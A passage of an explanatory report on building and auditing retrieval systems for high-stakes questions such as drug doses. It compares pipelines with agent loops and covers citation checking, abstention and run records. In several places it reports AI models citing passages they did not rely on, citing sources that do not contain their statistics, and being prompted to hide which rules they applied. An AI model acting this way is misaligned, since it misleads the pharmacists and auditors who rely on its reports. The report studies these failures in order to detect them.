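The averages hide large differences on individual questions. On 18 questions, the agent found the key document only in a later search, and on these it outscored the pipeline by 0.54 points. In one case, the archive's software had split a document about an imperial edict into two passages. The pipeline kept only one passage per document, in this case the wrong one, and concluded that no record existed. The agent first found the same useless passage, then rephrased its query to include the date and retrieved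 the other one. Letting the pipeline keep both passages could also have fixed this.

In another case, the question was how much customs revenue officials had actually transferred to Fujian. The pipeline correctly answered 340,000 taels. The agent first looked for the final total, then searched for the total amount allocated, found a later, separate transfer, and added three transfers together to get 1,100,000. Each of the three figures had a genuine source, so a reviewer who checked the citations would have caught the mistake only by asking whether the figures belonged in the same sum.

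Chen and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 read both answers with their cited passages and choose between them. This raised the score to 4.36, significantly above either system alone. When one answer was better and GPT-5.5 made a choice, it was right 50 times out of 67. The method requires running both systems, and its error rate of about one in four in those cases is too high for choosing a drug dose. If a hospital runs both, it should send any disagreements between them to the pharmacist.

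### A router at Meta

An organisation can instead choose between the two designs for each question before answering it. *Compliance Brain Assistant* (Zhu, Fang et al., 2025) describes a system at Meta that does this for employees' compliance questions. A small model, Llama 3.1-8B, routes each question using a prompt that contains a simple rule and ten examples. The rule sends questions that need information about an internal record to a ReAct agent and all others to plain RAG.

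| Questions | Measure | Model alone | Plain RAG | ReAct agent | Router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on compliance concepts | Pass rate | 20% | 76% | 42% | 82% |
| 14 on regulations | Pass rate | 42.9% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| 54 record lookups | Average match rate | 9.6% | 9.8% | 69.7% | 67.5% |

A model judge decided whether an answer passed. The match rate is the share of expected keywords that appeared in the answer.

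The agent did badly on concept questions because it chose unsuitable tools. According to the logs, it picked fast ones, such as a keyword search, and answered after a single step, which also made it the quickest of the four at 9.1 seconds. It had access to the same retrieval service as plain RAG, so making that service the default would probably have closed much of the gap.

Plain RAG could not answer the record lookups because it could not open the records. These results show that such questions need a tool that reads records, but they don't show that a loop is necessary. For a question like "who owns this record?", a fixed pipeline that takes the record's number and looks up the owner would probably do as well as a loop.

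The evidence for the router is thin. Zhu and colleagues tested it on 15 questions, and it routed 13 (86.7%) correctly. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. On the regulation questions, each answer changes the score by seven percentage points, and the three Meta systems beat the model alone by two answers. The router's lead over plain RAG on concept questions was also small, at 41 passes to 38. It could gain on plain RAG only by sending some questions to the agent, which did much worse on that set, so the three extra passes may well be luck.

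### Enterprise benchmarks

ReAct agents have done well on several benchmarks of company documents, but the comparisons favour loops less than they seem to. In *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*, Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025) used language models to simulate a software company with 530 employees and 39,190 items such as chat messages, documents and meeting transcripts. On this benchmark, HERB, a ReAct agent running GPT-4o averaged 32.96 out of 100, while the best fixed pipeline, which combined keyword and embedding search, averaged 20.61.

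The agent also had eight lookup tools that the pipeline lacked, such as one for matching company names to customer numbers. About 84% of the agent's lead came from questions about customers, on which it scored 41.35 and every pipeline scored zero. Without those questions, the agent would average 30.2 and the pipeline 27.5. On questions about the content of documents, which are closest to searching medical guidance, the pipeline scored higher, at 34.87 to the agent's 32.22.

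Both designs were poor at abstaining when the data held no answer. The pipeline recognised such questions 25% of the time, while the agent recognised them 23% of the time with GPT-4o and only 6% with o4-mini. Choubey and colleagues read 50 of the agent's runs and found that it tended to rely on the first result instead of searching further. These are old models, but later studies still cite the result as a reason to prefer a loop.

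One of those studies, *WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026), generated four collections of workplace emails and wrote 100 questions about them. With GPT-5.4, a ReAct agent with combined search had a higher final score on all four collections than an adapted version of Onyx, an open-source research agent. The largest gap was 0.792 to 0.686. ReAct's answers were more complete, while Onyx's stayed closer to the question. Both systems are loops, so the study cannot show whether a pipeline would have done worse.

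Ding, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows*, wrote 1,573 new questions about the HERB company, such as which promises were still open on a given date. Citing HERB's 2025 result, they didn't test a fixed search pipeline, but they did test a fixed procedure that skips search and puts the project's whole history up to that date into the prompt. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this procedure scored 52.9 and the ReAct agent scored 31.4. If the relevant guidance fits into the model's prompt, a hospital should try including all of it before building a loop.

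The quality of the loop also matters a great deal. In a pilot on 282 of the questions, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 5.5, scored 52.7, compared with 28.5 for the ReAct agent and 53.3 for the full history. It found only somewhat more of the needed evidence (55.7% against 47.1%) but collected far less irrelevant material. Ding and colleagues point out that Claude Code has better search tools and planning as well as a different model, so the pilot cannot show how much of the difference comes from the model. Still, it suggests that results from basic ReAct agents, including the loop that did worse than a single search in the Wyoming transport study, may underestimate what a well-built loop can do.

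### What extra searching costs

Esfandiarpoor and colleagues provide the best evidence that a loop can find better documents, but they also report some of the highest costs. On ViDoRe v3, a benchmark of company and government documents that covers finance, medicines and energy, their agent scored 69.22 on NDCG@10 with Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 64.36 for a single embedding search. On BRIGHT, whose questions require more reasoning, the agent scored 50.79 and the single search scored 38.28.

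The single search took 0.67 seconds. The agent took 107 seconds on average across two models and read 764,100 input tokens per question. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million input tokens, the input alone would cost about $1.53 per question.

The agent here took 160 times as long, whereas the one Ferrazzi and colleagues tested took 1.5 times as long. The main reason for the difference is that NVIDIA's team timed only the search, while the other team timed everything up to the finished answer, including a pipeline step in which a language model rewrote the question. The NVIDIA agent also searched much more, with 9.2 searches per question on Opus 4.5. A builder should therefore compare complete systems on the organisation's own questions. A wait of nearly two minutes may be fine for a lawyer preparing a case, but a pharmacist with a queue of patients would probably stop using the system.

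Improving the search can also help more than adding a loop. With the weaker of two embedding models, a loop running the open model gpt-oss-120b raised the ViDoRe score from 55.83 to 62.42. Switching to the stronger embedding model, without a loop, raised it to 64.36.

### Getting the same answer twice

If two pharmacists ask a decision-support system about the same patient, they should get the same dose. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) measured this kind of consistency in a system at Adobe that answers questions about product documentation. They asked 739 questions ten times each, with the same model, documents and settings. The agent found the right page in all ten runs for 50.9% of questions, in none for 30.6%, and in only some runs for the other 18.5%.

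A single test would have hidden this, because the agent's average of 61.5% was almost the same as the 61.8% for a system that searched once. The answers differed more. A model judge rated the agent's answers as far more comprehensive (97.0% against 74.4%), but the retrieved documents supported only 82.9% of their claims, compared with 95.7% for the single search. For regulated work, a more complete answer is worse if its extra claims have no source. The exact figures are uncertain because Gupta and colleagues did not check the judge, GPT-4o, against human ratings.

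Among the ten answers to each question, about a quarter of the pairs differed in meaning. In 44% of these pairs, the two runs first diverged in how they searched, often because one began with more searches than the other. In another 18%, the searches were the same and only the final writing differed. This group included 185 pairs of answers that directly contradicted each other. A fixed pipeline also has the problem of differences in the final writing if a language model writes its answer. For a dose, the software, not the language model, should copy the threshold from the passage and make the comparison.

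Adding fixed rules around a loop does not reliably make it consistent. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) tested a set of constraints that included a fixed order of states, one permitted tool in each state and a limit on retries. The constraints made results more reproducible in one of four combinations of model and task and less reproducible in two, with no detectable effect in the fourth. The checks in the dosing loop are still worthwhile because they force the run to collect the required evidence, but the hospital has to measure consistency separately.

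### A decision procedure

1. Collect real questions and ask staff what they would look up for each. If they can list every lookup in advance, use a fixed pipeline, even a long one. The dosing question belongs here, since a programmer can write every lookup from the earlier example run into a pipeline. For a less familiar question, running a loop is a good way to discover the steps first.

2. Get the search working well before adding a loop, then read the pipeline's failures. A loop is worth trying where the right search depended on something that only an earlier result could reveal. A patient with several conditions, whose guidance for one drug leads to warnings about another, might be such a case.

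3. If both designs are in use, route questions by a plain rule where possible, such as which form the pharmacist opened. If a model does the routing, test it on hundreds of questions. The pipeline should also abstain when it lacks the evidence, so that a misdirected question leads to a referral and not a wrong answer.

4. Match the checks to the harm a mistake could do. One run of a loop is enough to help an employee find a policy page, because a wrong page is easy to spot. If a mistake could injure someone, the loop needs a required list of evidence and a person who decides. Running it three times and referring any disagreement adds some protection, but less than it seems to. If one run in ten gives a wrong answer, three independent runs will include at least one wrong answer only 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271). If every run makes the same mistake, there is no disagreement to notice.

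5. Where people with the same facts must get the same result, as with a dose or a public benefit, let a fixed rule produce the result and use the loop only to gather evidence. If the loop keeps taking the same path, turn that path into a pipeline. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes this practice in a working system and puts reproducibility at roughly 50% for free agent runs, 90% for an intermediate form and 100% for the finished workflow. Staff should check the path carefully first, because a fixed workflow will repeat any mistake in it every time.

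## Tying each statement to a source and checking the citation

The pharmacist sees statements with links to passages, whether a pipeline or a loop wrote the recommendation. A link can fail because the source does not exist, because the source does not support the statement, or because the model wrote the statement from memory, even though the source supports it.

An organisation with its own index can almost eliminate invented sources if its software gives each retrieved passage an identifier and rejects any citation to an identifier that the run did not return. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, used a similar filter on AI research systems, comparing the web addresses in each report with a log of the pages the system had retrieved. The filter should accept only source documents, because one of those systems, MS-Agent, sometimes cited notes that another of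 its agents had written.

The other two failures are harder to detect. A citation lacks support if the passage does not back the statement, and it lacks faithfulness if the model did not rely on the passage. Some papers use "faithfulness" to mean support, so a buyer should ask which of the two a vendor has measured.

### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the ALCE benchmark and the usual measures of support. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support a statement.

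To calculate them, let φ(P, s) be 1 if the passages P support statement s, and 0 if they do not. A statement with cited passages C has a recall of 1 if φ(C, s) = 1. A citation c to that statement is irrelevant if it cannot support the statement alone and the other citations can do so without it:

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

A citation has a precision of 1 if its statement has full support and the citation is not irrelevant. Every citation attached to a statement without full support therefore scores 0. If two passages each support a statement on their own, neither counts as irrelevant, because Gao and colleagues did not want to penalise writers who give extra sources for an important claim.

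Suppose the dosing system writes five statements with six citations:

| Statement | Cited sources | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's clearance is 38 mL/min | Laboratory record | Yes |
| The fifth edition is current | Register of editions | Yes |
| The fifth edition halves the dose below 45 mL/min | Recommendation 4.2 | Yes |
| This patient's clearance is low enough to halve the dose | Laboratory record; Recommendation 4.2 | Yes, by the two together |
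| The patient is not on dialysis | Guidance section on dialysis | No, the section has no data about this patient |

Four of the five statements have full support, so recall is 4/5 = 0.80. Five of the six citations are needed, so precision is 5/6 = 0.83.

Both scores weight all statements equally, although the unsupported one could change the dose. Neither depends on a source's status, so a citation to the withdrawn edition would score just as well. A hospital can use the averages to compare systems, but it shouldn't release a particular recommendation just because its average is high.

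### Ways to produce citations

Most systems cite while writing. The software numbers the retrieved passages, and the model puts a passage's number after each statement. A system can also write the answer first and then look for a passage to cite for each statement.

Gao and colleagues compared two ways of adding citations, using a 2023 version of ChatGPT on ambiguous factual questions. When the model read five passages and cited them as it wrote, citation recall was 73.6%. When it answered from memory and software attached the closest passage afterwards, recall fell to 26.7%, although the answers contained nearly as many of the expected facts (38.3%, compared with 40.4% when the model read the passages). The drop in recall may not be due only to when the citations were added, since the second method also had the model write without seeing any documents. A more basic problem for traceability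 is that a passage found after the answer is complete cannot be where the answer came from.

A stricter method makes the model copy the exact words it relies on, and ordinary software then searches for those words in the passage. If the model quotes "below 30" but the passage has "below 45", the match fails. But a quotation that stops just before "except in patients on dialysis" would still match. Hirsch and colleagues therefore check in their evaluation that the quoted words appear verbatim in the source, and have a model judge whether together they support the statement.

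The results favour copying snippets over writing notes from several documents. In two of the systems studied, Nvidia's AI-Q and MS-Agent, 3.8% and 6.4% of copied snippets, respectively, had lost important context. In AI-Q, the agents that wrote research notes from several documents made mistakes in 70.8% of sampled sentences. The notes faced a stricter test, because a missing citation also counted as a mistake and snippets get their citations automatically, but the gap is still very large.

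Hirsch and colleagues then gave AI-Q's report-writing agent the snippets instead of the notes. On 50 research tasks, precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%. Simply telling the agent not to use uncited information raised recall by about the same amount. Each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the gains in recall could be due to chance, but both changes are easy enough to try.

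*Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) reports that forcing models to cite single sentences lowered citation quality, most of all in larger models, while answer correctness stayed stable. The study did not measure how much time short citations save the reader. A reasonable compromise for regulations is to cite the whole subsection and highlight the decisive sentence, which keeps a rule and its exception on the same screen.

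### Limiting what each section may cite

Before writing begins, an evidence store determines what the model can cite. Atlassian, a software company, built its research system ADORE this way (You, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Orchestrating Specialized Agents for Trustworthy Enterprise RAG*).

ADORE first asks the user to clarify a vague request and proposes a plan that the user can edit. As it searches, it saves sources and excerpts in a "Memory Bank" that links each claim to its evidence. For every planned section, the bank lists the evidence that the section may use and the points that need support. The model then writes each section using only that section's evidence.

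ADORE uses the same links to determine when to stop searching. After each round, it checks whether every section has enough support. If a section does not, it searches for the missing evidence and rewrites that section. It stops when the evidence covers the plan and the citations are stable, rather than after a set number of rounds. You et al. do not give a numerical threshold for either condition.

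A hospital could use the same design to allow only fifth-edition passages in the part of an answer that states the threshold. This is safer than telling the model to ignore the withdrawn edition, because the model never receives that edition when writing that part. But the design does not guarantee that the cited source supports the statement. The model can still write from memory and attach a permitted passage, and ADORE's summaries of long sources might leave out an exception.

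The published results do not show whether ADORE's citations are accurate, and You et al. leave measuring this to future work. On DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 difficult research tasks, ADORE scored 52.65 for report quality, just ahead of the next system at 52.44. In another comparison, a model judge preferred its reports to those of ChatGPT Deep Research 77.2% of the time and rated them worse 4.4% of the time.

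In the test by Hirsch and colleagues, AI-Q scored 52.6 on the same quality scale, but more than a third of the statements that needed support lacked it. A report can be well organised, thorough and easy to read while its citations are poor.

### Where automatic support checks go wrong

Most systems check citations with an entailment model, because nobody can read every citation by hand. The model receives a passage and a statement and decides whether the passage, if true, establishes the statement. Gao and colleagues found that their automatic scores agreed with human labels 85.1% of the time on citation recall and 77.6% on citation precision.

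Newer checkers also disagree with people fairly often. Hirsch and colleagues asked graduate students to sort 50 sentences into six categories, such as "hallucination" and "insufficient citations", and their automatic method chose the same category 76% of the time. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), which included non-text sources, the best model judge reached an F1 of 73.1 out of 100 against human labels.

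These overall scores do not show how often a checker fails to catch a wrong number, an omitted exception or a dropped condition. A hospital needs to test each type of error separately, which it can do by introducing errors into answers it knows are correct.

A checker that relies too much on similar wording may accept a statement that gives 30 when the source gives 45. Software can compare the numbers directly, but it must also compare the drug and the unit, since the passage may contain the right number for a different drug.

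Conditions are harder to compare. A checker may accept "Halve the dose below 45" because every word of it is in the cited passage, even though the passage limits this rule to adults and so does not support the statement as written. When an exception is in another section, the cited passage may fully support the statement, so the checker is right to accept it, but the recommendation can still be wrong for a patient on dialysis. Checking the cited passage alone cannot find that mistake. The loop has to retrieve the exception first, so the list of required evidence includes it.

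Checkers also reject good citations. In one case from *SEVA* (2026), the statement was that a policy aimed to reduce emissions, and the source described a regulation meant to lower greenhouse gas output. The checker rejected the statement because "emissions" is the broader term. *SEVA* attributes this to training that rewarded the checker more for naming a specific error than for accepting a statement.

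*ALiiCE* (2024) notes that a checker can also miss evidence when the cited passages are longer than it can read. The paper adds that the ALCE precision rule can mark a reasonable citation as irrelevant if that citation supports only part of a sentence and another supports all of it. Splitting a sentence into separate claims before checking reduces this problem.

### Whether the model relied on the source it cites

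A citation can pass every support check even if the model ignored the passage. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation, where the model answers from memory and then finds a passage that agrees. They call a citation faithful only if the model had retrieved the passage, the passage supports the statement, and the passage causally influenced the statement.

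Researchers tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, on questions it answered from five Wikipedia passages. They took a few words that the model had written with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. If the model now cited the altered passage, it was probably matching words rather than showing where its answer came from.

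The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but not previously cited, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These percentages include only cases in which the original statement reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) states that up to 57% of citations in current RAG systems are post-rationalised, which is a broader claim than the test supports. Wallat and colleagues tested one model, on passages edited to mislead it, so their result shows that the problem exists but not how common it is in normal use.

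Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and included a control. They added four words to a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, and the model moved its citation to that passage in 9.1% to 14.8% of cases on three Wikipedia-based datasets and 2.9% on a set of web questions. The control measured how often the model cited the same passage without the added words. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for who played the Joker in a Batman film. After Khan and Bhuyan added four words to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, it cited that summary instead.

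The study also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was slightly worse on the web questions. The study could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so it might have missed a smaller improvement. It gave every agent the same five passages and did not let them search.

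Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that, throughout the test, a model that cites the altered passage may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the altered passage contains the words. The test is good evidence that citations can depend on superficial matches, but weaker evidence that the model answered from memory.

An experiment on a model's internal values also suggests that citation relies on superficial matching. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones changed the decision to cite. The decision depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of its answer mattered less than they had expected. They tested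 a small model on simple questions in a fixed format, so larger models may work differently.

In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether models' legal verdicts depend on the authorities the models name. They gave seven open-weight models the facts of a case and asked, for example, whether Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights had been violated. Then they kept the facts the same and asked about a different article. The models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of answers, but on European human rights cases and US Supreme Court cases, their verdicts changed only 30.0% to 76.7% of the time.

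An unchanged verdict is not always a mistake, because the facts may violate both articles or neither, so Sadhu and colleagues treat these figures as descriptive. In a test on US precedents, verdicts changed at most 21.7% of the time. But the researchers replaced only the precedent's name and left the surrounding text in place, so a model that had read the text properly had little reason to change its answer. The study used about 30 cases per model in each test and did not involve retrieval.

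If a passage supports the statement, the pharmacist can verify the dose whether or not the model relied on that passage. Faithfulness matters more when the guidance changes. A model that has memorised 45 will look reliable until a sixth edition sets the threshold at 50. It may then write 45 and cite the new edition. Faithfulness also matters where the law requires the actual reasons for a decision, as with refusals of credit.

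*The Deterministic Horizon* suggests measuring reliance by removing the cited passage:

score = Pr(statement | passage present) − Pr(statement | passage removed)

A score near zero suggests that the model did not need the passage. But if two passages contain the same threshold, removing one may have no effect even if the model used it. For doses, changing the threshold is a better test. In a test copy of the index, staff could change the threshold from 45 to 50 in every current passage and ask about a patient with a clearance of 47. A system that relies on the guidance should switch from the full dose to half.

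### How accurate citations are in search agents

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as web research agents on 130 questions. Their software extracted each citation with its statement and opened the cited page. A model judge then decided whether the page covered the same subject and whether it supported the facts in the statement. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported the facts only 39% to 77% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, and GPT-5 Mini did worst. The models predate the current generation, so newer ones may do better.

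Two features of the method probably lower these scores. The judge compares each statement with one source at a time, so a statement that needs two sources can fail against both. In the dosing table, "this patient's clearance is low enough to halve the dose" would fail this way, although its two sources together support it. The software also applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the citation may not have been meant to cover.

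Other studies report very different numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search on DeepResearch Bench. It also cites DRACO, a benchmark based on real requests to the search company Perplexity, on which the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The numbers differ partly because accuracy per citation ignores statements with no citation. Hirsch and colleagues counted those statements too, on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, and found recall of 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, a third open-source system.

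They also traced each error to the agent that introduced it. In AI-Q, the agent that assembles the final report introduced 84.7% of the errors, even though it made far fewer errors per sentence than the agents that wrote its notes. Most of its errors involved missing or incomplete citations, and about 30% were statements that its material did not support. TrajectoryKit ran on a much smaller model, and nearly all its errors were unsupported statements, often precise statistics cited to sources that did not contain them.

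A statement the model invented has to be removed, but if the model lost the citation to a genuine source while combining notes, software can restore the link. A support check on the final report alone can't distinguish these two errors, which is another reason to log each agent's run.

### Whether more searching helps

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models. The table shows how often the cited page supported the facts.

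| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall is 42 percentage points. The rates for working links and relevance stayed above 92%, so a reader who only clicked on links would not have noticed any decline. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. Some of the fall could also come from their method, because an agent that searches more will probably write more statements that combine several sources, and the judge is likely to fail those.

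The Adobe study of repeated runs avoids that problem by comparing claims with all the retrieved documents. It too found less support for the agent's claims than for those of a single search. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) reports a similar contrast between products. Gemini's research agent produced the most supported citations, about 111 per report, but its citation accuracy was notably lower than Perplexity's.

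Two smaller experiments suggest that extra searches alone do little to improve citations. When Gao and colleagues let the 2023 ChatGPT search while it wrote, citation recall fell from 73.6% to 58.3%, although their software removed each passage after one step to save space, which current models would not need. In *RAGentA*, Besrour, He and colleagues (2025) filtered the passages, added inline citations and searched again for anything missing. Support rose from 0.64 to 0.70 on a scale from −1 to 1, but they found that the second search contributed little.

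A system should search until it has all the required evidence, because stopping earlier made answers much less accurate in the HotpotQA experiments. It should then write the answer using only the passages that supply that evidence. For the dosing question, the final prompt needs perhaps five short items, even if the loop opened twenty documents to find them.

### When the system should decline to answer

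An abstention rule defines when the system refers a question to a person. For a dose, the rule could trigger a referral if a required item is missing, a required statement fails its support check, the edition is not current, or two current sources disagree. Ordinary software should apply the rule, because prompt instructions were not enough for the Zurich drone assistant.

A stricter rule prevents more wrong answers but also refers more questions that the system would have answered correctly. Suppose that, out of 1,000 draft answers, 50 are wrong. The figures here are invented:

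| Rule | Wrong drafts referred | Wrong answers shown | Correct drafts referred needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Strict | 45 | 5 | 190 |

The strict rule prevents 15 more wrong answers but causes 150 more needless referrals, or ten for each wrong answer prevented. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer could injure a patient and a referral takes a pharmacist five minutes, but not for an assistant that finds policy pages. Staff who see too many needless referrals may also stop reading them carefully.

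In general, the system should answer only if

chance of error × cost of a wrong answer < cost of a referral

If a wrong dose is as bad as 200 referrals, the chance of error has to be below 0.5%. The hospital has to estimate that chance from past questions that passed the same checks, rather than ask the model for it. Even if every answer had been correct, it would need about 600 such questions to be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.5%.

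A high abstention rate does not show that a system is careful. In the tests by Khan and Bhuyan, models replied "I don't know" to between 15% and 52% of questions, depending on the model and the dataset. The agent that abstained most had learned to run several searches but could not search in these tests. Khan and Bhuyan suspect that it abstained where it would normally have searched again. To judge an abstention rule, an organisation needs to know how many of the referred questions the system would have got wrong.

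### Checking answers against explicit rules

Software can catch some mistakes by testing an exact rule, without a language model. For example, it can flag an answer that gives a full dose while stating a clearance of 38 and a threshold of 45.

*VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2025) presents a system that answers questions about company filings using Claude Sonnet 4 with a calculator, a Python tool and web search. The system includes more than 80 rules for financial questions, each written in both plain language and SMT-LIB, a formal language that logic software can check. One rule defines a company's current ratio as its current assets divided by its current liabilities.

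| System | Factually correct, according to a model judge |
|---|---|
| Embedding search with reranking | 52.4% |
| The same search with an agent, its tools and web search | 90.4% |
| The agent with rules | 94.7% |

Most of the gain came from the agent, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the calculator from that of the web search. An organisation that allows only approved documents could not use the web search, so it should not expect the same improvement.

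VERAFI ("Verified Agentic Financial Intelligence") puts a selection of its rules into the model's prompt as guidance. The model can ignore or misapply these rules, and VERAFI does not check the finished answer against them. The prompt also includes an instruction not to mention rule numbers or validation details in the answer, so an auditor who reads it cannot tell which rules the model applied, if any.

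The 4.3-point gain from the rules is also uncertain. The questions covered the filings of only four companies, and the paper does not state the number of questions. The published retrieval hit rates are all multiples of 1/21, which suggests about 21 questions. If so, one question would change the score by more than the entire gain.

A hospital can run real checks after the answer by having the model fill in separate fields for the drug, clearance, threshold, edition, dialysis status and dose. Software then applies rules such as these:

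- The cited passage contains the stated threshold for the same drug and unit.
- The register lists the cited edition as current.
- If the clearance is below the threshold and the patient is not on dialysis, the recommended dose is half.

If a rule fails, the software blocks the answer and records which rule failed and with what values. It can also write the final sentence from the fields, so the wording cannot contradict the checked values. The rules would still accept a threshold that the extraction software had attached to the wrong drug when the hospital built its index.

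## Recording the run and leaving the decision to a person

A colleague, an inspector or a court may ask about the pharmacist's decision years later, after the hospital has replaced the model, the index and perhaps the guidance. They will then rely on the run record, the stored log of that one question, and on whatever the pharmacist wrote when accepting or rejecting the answer.

### What goes into the record

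Suppose the pharmacist asked about the dose on 5 March 2026, four days after the fifth edition took effect and five days before staff loaded it into the index. The hospital's software did not yet look up editions in the separate register. The record of that run might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Run, time and user | Run 412; 5 March 2026, 10:14; pharmacist 27 |
| Question | Should this patient's dose be halved? |
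| Model and prompt | Model identifier and settings; provider and route; prompt version 12 |
| Index | Snapshot of 2 March 2026 |
| Tool call 1 | Fetch latest kidney clearance, patient 8831. Result: 38 mL/min, sample of 4 March |
| Tool call 2 | Search guidance for the drug and "kidney clearance", status "current". Result: Recommendation 4.2, 4th edition, "halve the dose below 30"; hash 9f2c… |
| Answer | Full dose, citing Recommendation 4.2, 4th edition |
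| Checks | Run returned the cited passage: pass. Threshold matches passage: pass. Index labels the edition current: pass |
| Decision | Pharmacist 27 accepted at 10:16. Reason: "38 is above 30" |

A hash is a short string calculated from a text. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different hash, so an auditor can confirm that a stored passage is the one the model received. The hospital must keep the passage too, because nobody can recover the text from its hash. It can also include each record's hash in the next record, which makes later edits to the log easy to detect.

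The record should keep failed calls and retries separate from successful attempts, as *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) recommends. The paper also shows why the record should include the model's raw output. In its experiment, the software filled in a default when it could not find a valid decision in the output, and the logs did not show which decisions were defaults. With logs like these in a hospital, a later reader could mistake a software fault for advice from the model.

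### How an auditor finds the withdrawn edition

Every check in the example passed, and the pharmacist gave a sensible reason. An auditor can still find the mistake by comparing the edition in each cited passage with the dates in the register. The register lists the fourth edition as ending on 1 March, but the run took place on 5 March.

The index snapshot then shows that the fifth edition was missing, so no search could have returned it, and the hospital needs to repair its loading procedure. If the snapshot had contained the edition, tool call 2 would show whether the search or the model caused the error.

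The auditor can also search all records from 1 to 10 March for the same passage hash, which finds every answer that relied on the old threshold. Most of the patients in these records will have received the right dose anyway, because the two editions differ only for clearances from 30 up to 45. The stored clearances show which patients someone needs to contact.

### Checking that the record is complete

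A log can lose tool calls without anyone noticing. Khatchadourian (2026) tested this in *DFAH-Bench* on 48 runs of a simple accounting task, first deleting the first recorded call from each run and then deleting every call. The damaged records still agreed perfectly with each other because every repeat had lost the same calls. A check for the tools that each task required caught 24 of the 48 damaged records but missed the runs that could have finished without tools. Comparing the records with a second log, written when each tool finished, caught all 48.

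The test didn't measure how often real logs lose calls. But a second log takes little work to add, since the records system and the search service can each keep their own list of requests.

The files also need to be linked to each other. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), a paper on agents that develop trading strategies, had a language model audit 44 run records in three forms, with the same number of lookups for each.

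| What the auditor received | Requested evidence found | Runs replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Files organised by stage, with links between them | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| The same files without that organisation | 43.2% | 0 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 |

A patient person might handle a disorganised folder better than the model, but would probably find it tedious. Each tool call, passage, check and decision should carry its run number.

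### Replaying a run and running it again

To replay a run from stored results, software reuses the saved tool results and model output and reruns only the ordinary code, such as the checks, without calling the model. Replaying run 412 gives the full dose again and shows that the threshold of 30 came from the fourth edition. The hospital can add its new register check to the replay and confirm that it would have blocked the answer.

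Rerunning the question sends it to the model and the current index. In July, the system would find the threshold of 45 and recommend half the dose. That is the right dose, but it doesn't show what the system recommended on 5 March, and it could make it look as if the pharmacist had ignored good advice.

A hospital can also rerun the model with the tool results held fixed to see how much the model's own behaviour varies. As Khatchadourian points out in *Replayable Financial Agents*, a saved list of results isn't enough for this, because the model may write a new query the second time. The experiment needs a rule for handling new queries, and a good one is to run them on a saved snapshot of the index from the day of the original run.

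### Why a rerun can give a different answer

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model picks its next token. In practice, the same prompt often produces different text even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token and the text should be the same every time.

The cause starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition matters:

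(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains how this affects the user. A server processes many people's requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The pharmacist's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The company asked a Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company kept the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

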